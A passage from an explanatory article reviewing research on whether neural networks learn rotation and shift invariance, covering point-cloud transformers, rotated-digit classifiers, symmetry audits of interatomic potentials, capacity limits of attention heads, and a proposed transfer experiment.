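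Invariance to rotation extends beyond the training data because attention scores a pair of points as xᵀBy, and training can turn this into an inner product that no rotation changes. Training on rotations of less than 90 degrees is evidently enough to move B toward that form, and the scores then stay the same under larger rotations too. B doesn't have to match that form exactly, because attention depends only on the differences between a point's scores for the other points. No inner product stays the same under shears or uneven stretches, so invariance to them doesn't extend in this way.

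For shifts, most points in the trained network instead attended to a single landmark point, and the layer roughly subtracted its position, leaving coordinates relative to the landmark. This subtraction cancels a shift of any size as long as the landmark stays the same. If every point moves by t, the difference between a point's attention scores for y and z changes by tᵀB(y − z), which grows with the shift. A large enough shift could therefore change which point serves as the landmark, which would explain why shifts extrapolated worst.

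This result and the failure on digits are probably both right. An inner product is unchanged by rotation only if both vectors rotate together. The points of a chair do, but a kernel method compares a test image of an upright 5 with training images of tilted 5s, which do not rotate with it. A vision transformer compares parts of the same image, but rotating the image moves its contents to other patches, each with its own position embedding, so an equally simple shortcut is probably harder to find.

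The two studies also withheld different data from training. Santos-Escriche and colleagues rotated every class by the same range of angles, while Perin and Deny removed a position from one class and left it in the others. The transformer results therefore show that an invariance can extend to larger rotations, but not that it would extend to a class that had never been rotated. The transformers also had only about 51,000 weights, and the researchers have not yet intervened on the mechanisms to confirm that they cause the invariance.

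### The same answers by different routes

A network may classify every version of a digit correctly without treating the versions as the same digit. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small fully connected networks on MNIST digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, leaving out the 9s. One network had the symmetry built in through shared weights. Another learned from the rotated copies alone, and a third learned from the copies with a penalty on any change in its raw class scores when a digit was rotated.

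| Network | Accuracy | Change in raw scores when the digit turns | Overlap in the pixels that drive the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotated copies | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotated copies and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The last column compares the pixels that most influenced the decision before and after rotation, where 1 is a perfect match. The network trained on rotated copies was nearly as accurate as the symmetric one, but it used largely different features for each orientation, in effect learning four digit readers. The classification objective does not penalize this as long as the network classifies all four versions of a digit correctly.

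Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. The invariance learned from rotated copies deteriorated quickly, even with a slight blend. The invariance from the built-in symmetry and from the penalty lasted, but the penalty lowered accuracy by seven points. The easiest way for a network to stop responding to rotation is to respond less to everything, and the networks with the penalty were less sensitive to any change in the input.

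A network that has learned nothing can also look invariant because it is insensitive to its input. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones. They report that invariance from augmentation carries over mildly to corrupted pictures, but warn that a steady output on pictures from a completely different domain may only mean that the network barely reacts to them. Invariance measured outside the training data is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on the same inputs.

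In theory, the average prediction of a large ensemble is equivariant even away from the training data, but only for the transformations used in training.

### How exact the symmetry is in released potentials

Results from digit classifiers with a few hundred thousand weights may not hold for models trained at full scale. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, audited 64 released potentials. In the rotation test, they randomly rotated 13-atom clusters, each made of one of ten elements, and checked whether the energy stayed the same and the forces rotated with the cluster.

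The audit converts each deviation d into a score, exp(−d/λ), where λ sets how strict the test is. For symmetries, λ is 0.001, so a deviation of 0.001 scores 0.37, one of 0.003 scores 0.05, and one of 0.008 scores 0.0003. The score is good at separating exact from nearly exact symmetry, but a score near zero does not imply a large error.

Most model families with rotational symmetry built in, including MACE, GRACE, NequIP and Allegro, scored above 0.98. PET, Orb and AllScAIP, which learn the symmetry from data, scored close to zero. The eSEN models, which are equivariant by design, scored between 0.73 and 0.98. Some of that shortfall may come from lower-precision arithmetic, which can make even a built-in symmetry inexact. Hänseroth and Dreßler identify it as a source of error in their strictest tests.

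A potential that is only approximately symmetric can still be the most accurate, as AllScAIP was on OMol25 in March 2026. But the audit shows that large datasets have not made the learned symmetry exact.

Reflection is a harder case for some models that build in rotation. One test uses a crystal in which only mirror symmetry forces a certain component of the stress to be zero. The UMA models, which have to learn reflection in training, scored 0.13 to 0.18. According to Bigi and colleagues, covering inversion takes just one extra copy of each structure, so the low scores may be due more to what the training sets contained than to any difficulty in learning the symmetry. Averaging the stress over the crystal and its mirror image makes the component zero again, but requires running the model a second time.

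Further training can also undo what a potential has learned. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a small MACE potential in three ways on 572 calculations for one material, molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. The version with all weights trainable had the lowest force error on held-out structures. Its rotation symmetry remained exact because the architecture guarantees it, but several properties without that guarantee were lost. When the researchers used this version to simulate a sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps. The lost properties were not symmetries like rotation, so the experiment is only an analogy. But a learned symmetry could erode in the same way if later training lacks the variety that produced it.

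### When a network is too small to be symmetric

Missing examples could explain all the failures described so far. But Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, prove that some models break a true symmetry even with unlimited symmetric data and perfect training, because they are too small.

Suppose a model must compute the cosine of the angle between two unit vectors x and y in three-dimensional space. The formula, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, uses three products. A model limited to two products can compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, but this ignores one axis, so the output can change when both vectors rotate together. A rotation-invariant model with two products can only output a constant. The first model has lower error, so good training will find it or a rotated copy of it.

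More generally, rotation sorts the patterns such a model can use into blocks of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The patterns in a block are equally useful, and a symmetric model has to use all of a block or none of it. Suppose the model has room for six patterns, and each is worth 1 in the first block, 0.64 in the second and 0.36 in the third. The best choice is the first two blocks and any two patterns from the third, worth 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 = 3.64. The best symmetric choice is the first two blocks with two places left empty, worth 2.92. If the noise has variance σ², the symmetric model is worse by 0.72/(2σ²).

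An attention head has the same limitation, because it compares two inputs through a fixed number of products, called the head dimension. Chlon and Chlon trained small heads on directions in space with squared error, at every dimension from 1 to 20. The trained heads were symmetric only at 1, 4, 9 and 16, where whole blocks fill the head dimension. Real transformers also apply a softmax to the scores, which blurs this pattern. When attention was concentrated on relatively few inputs, asymmetric heads beat every symmetric head in the comparison at 16 of the 20 dimensions. At dimension 10, training ended with an asymmetric head that was worse than the best symmetric one, so capacity can't explain that case.

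The limit probably matters little for large models of molecules. A head of dimension 64 has room for the first eight blocks, which capture most of a smooth function of the angle. But blocks grow quickly with the dimension of the input. For directions in 16 dimensions, the first four blocks have sizes 1, 16, 135 and 800, so a symmetric head of dimension 64 can't use any of the third. All the experiments are synthetic, and earlier layers in a deep network can avoid the limit by moving information between inputs. The theory can still help diagnose an asymmetry. If the asymmetry disappears when the heads become just large enough to complete a block, the cause was limited capacity, and more rotated copies would not have removed it.

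### Objects in unusual poses

Rotating an object in a photograph is harder to program than rotating the photograph itself, because the new view can show parts that the original hid, as when a chair is tipped onto its back. No simple rule on pixels describes this change, so a designer can't easily build the symmetry into the architecture or generate the altered copies from the photograph. For such rotations, the network usually has to rely on the poses in its training data and whatever it can transfer between objects.

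Perin and Deny cite several studies in which image classifiers did much worse on familiar objects in unfamiliar poses. Abbas and Deny (2023) found these classifiers especially weak on combinations, such as an object both rotated and changed in size. Ollikka and colleagues (2025) found that people recognized objects in unusual poses better than the best image classifiers and most of the vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. This result agrees with the tests on digits, but the comparison predates the current generation of models, so it can't show how large the gap is now.

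Some methods do better by training on pairs of views of the same object. Perin and Deny report that networks trained this way have generalized 3D rotations, to some extent, to object classes that were not in the training data. Unlike ordinary labels, the pairs identify which pictures differ only in pose.

### An experiment on transfer

One test is to train on some classes with every transformation and others with only part of the range, then vary the number of complete classes. Perin and Deny always used nine complete classes and one incomplete one, and varied the spacing between the angles. If their account is right, accuracy on the missing poses should depend on that spacing and hardly at all on whether there are ten complete classes or ten thousand, whereas if networks can learn the general rule, accuracy should rise with the number of complete classes at a fixed spacing.

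The objects would have to be new, rendered from 3D models, since no one can be sure which poses of a chair were in a large model's internet training data. The experimenters would need to include both networks trained from scratch and large pretrained ones, and to measure accuracy as well as invariance on the missing poses, since an insensitive network can be invariant without being accurate. They could run a simpler version now with the point-cloud transformers, by rotating nine kinds of furniture through the full circle and keeping the tenth upright. Those networks can easily learn the right rule, so failure would be strong evidence that learned invariance doesn't extend beyond the classes it was learned from. Success would not show whether invariance also extends to new classes when the architecture doesn't make the rule easy to learn.
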